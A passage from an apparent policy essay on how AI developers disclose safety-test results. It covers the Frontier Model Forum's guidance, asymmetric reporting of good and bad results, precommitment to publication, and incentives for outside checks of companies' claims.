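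Withholding hazardous information can also conflict with publishing unfavourable results. The Frontier Model Forum lets the amount of disclosure depend partly on what a test finds. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. Both positions are reasonable ways to limit the hazard, but together they would give the public detailed reports of good results and only brief statements of bad ones. Readers who knew about this pattern could also infer a bad result from a short report.

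Developers could mostly avoid this by deciding what to publish before they run the test. For example, a company could commit to publishing how often its model gave useful help with a weapon, and to withholding the prompts, whatever the result. If an unexpected result made even that number dangerous to publish, an outside reviewer could approve an exception. Navaie would require a public record of each exception, with the names of the people who approved it and a date for reconsidering it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers might share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

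Secrecy can also protect a company's sales. The Frontier Model Forum recommends naming a tested model if it is already available to the public, but later advises against publishing which model has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. It doesn't explain which advice applies when a model with such a weakness is already on sale. Customers and rival developers would have very different interests in whether the model is named, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to its developer.

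### What separates the cases

In many of the cases, the company or its researchers had published the missing fact, but where few people would see it. This was true of Anthropic's doubts about the severity of the Mythos flaws and of its revisions to the blackmail prompts. Rules about conditions and corrections would have helped in these cases with almost no extra work, whether the company was exaggerating a danger or playing it down.

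Meta's research, OpenAI's economic studies and the early days of the Hugging Face attack were different because outsiders had nothing to read, so better headlines would not have helped. Only a prior commitment to publish or an outsider with access to internal records could have helped, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to agree to either. Disclosure of ties differed in a similar way between two papers. *AI Security Priorities* carries a detailed statement because of RAND's policy, while the 2024 policy article was free to mention whichever ties its authors chose.

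Developers are therefore most likely to voluntarily adopt the rules that cost them least. The other rules are harder because, as Navaie describes, a company that pays for hostile checks of its own claims falls behind competitors that don't, so each waits for the others. Conferences could make checks a condition of publishing, and funders could spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Governments could also buy AI systems only from companies that accept such checks. In most of these cases, government purchasing would be more effective than conference rules, because a developer can announce a finding without a conference but may not want to lose a large customer.
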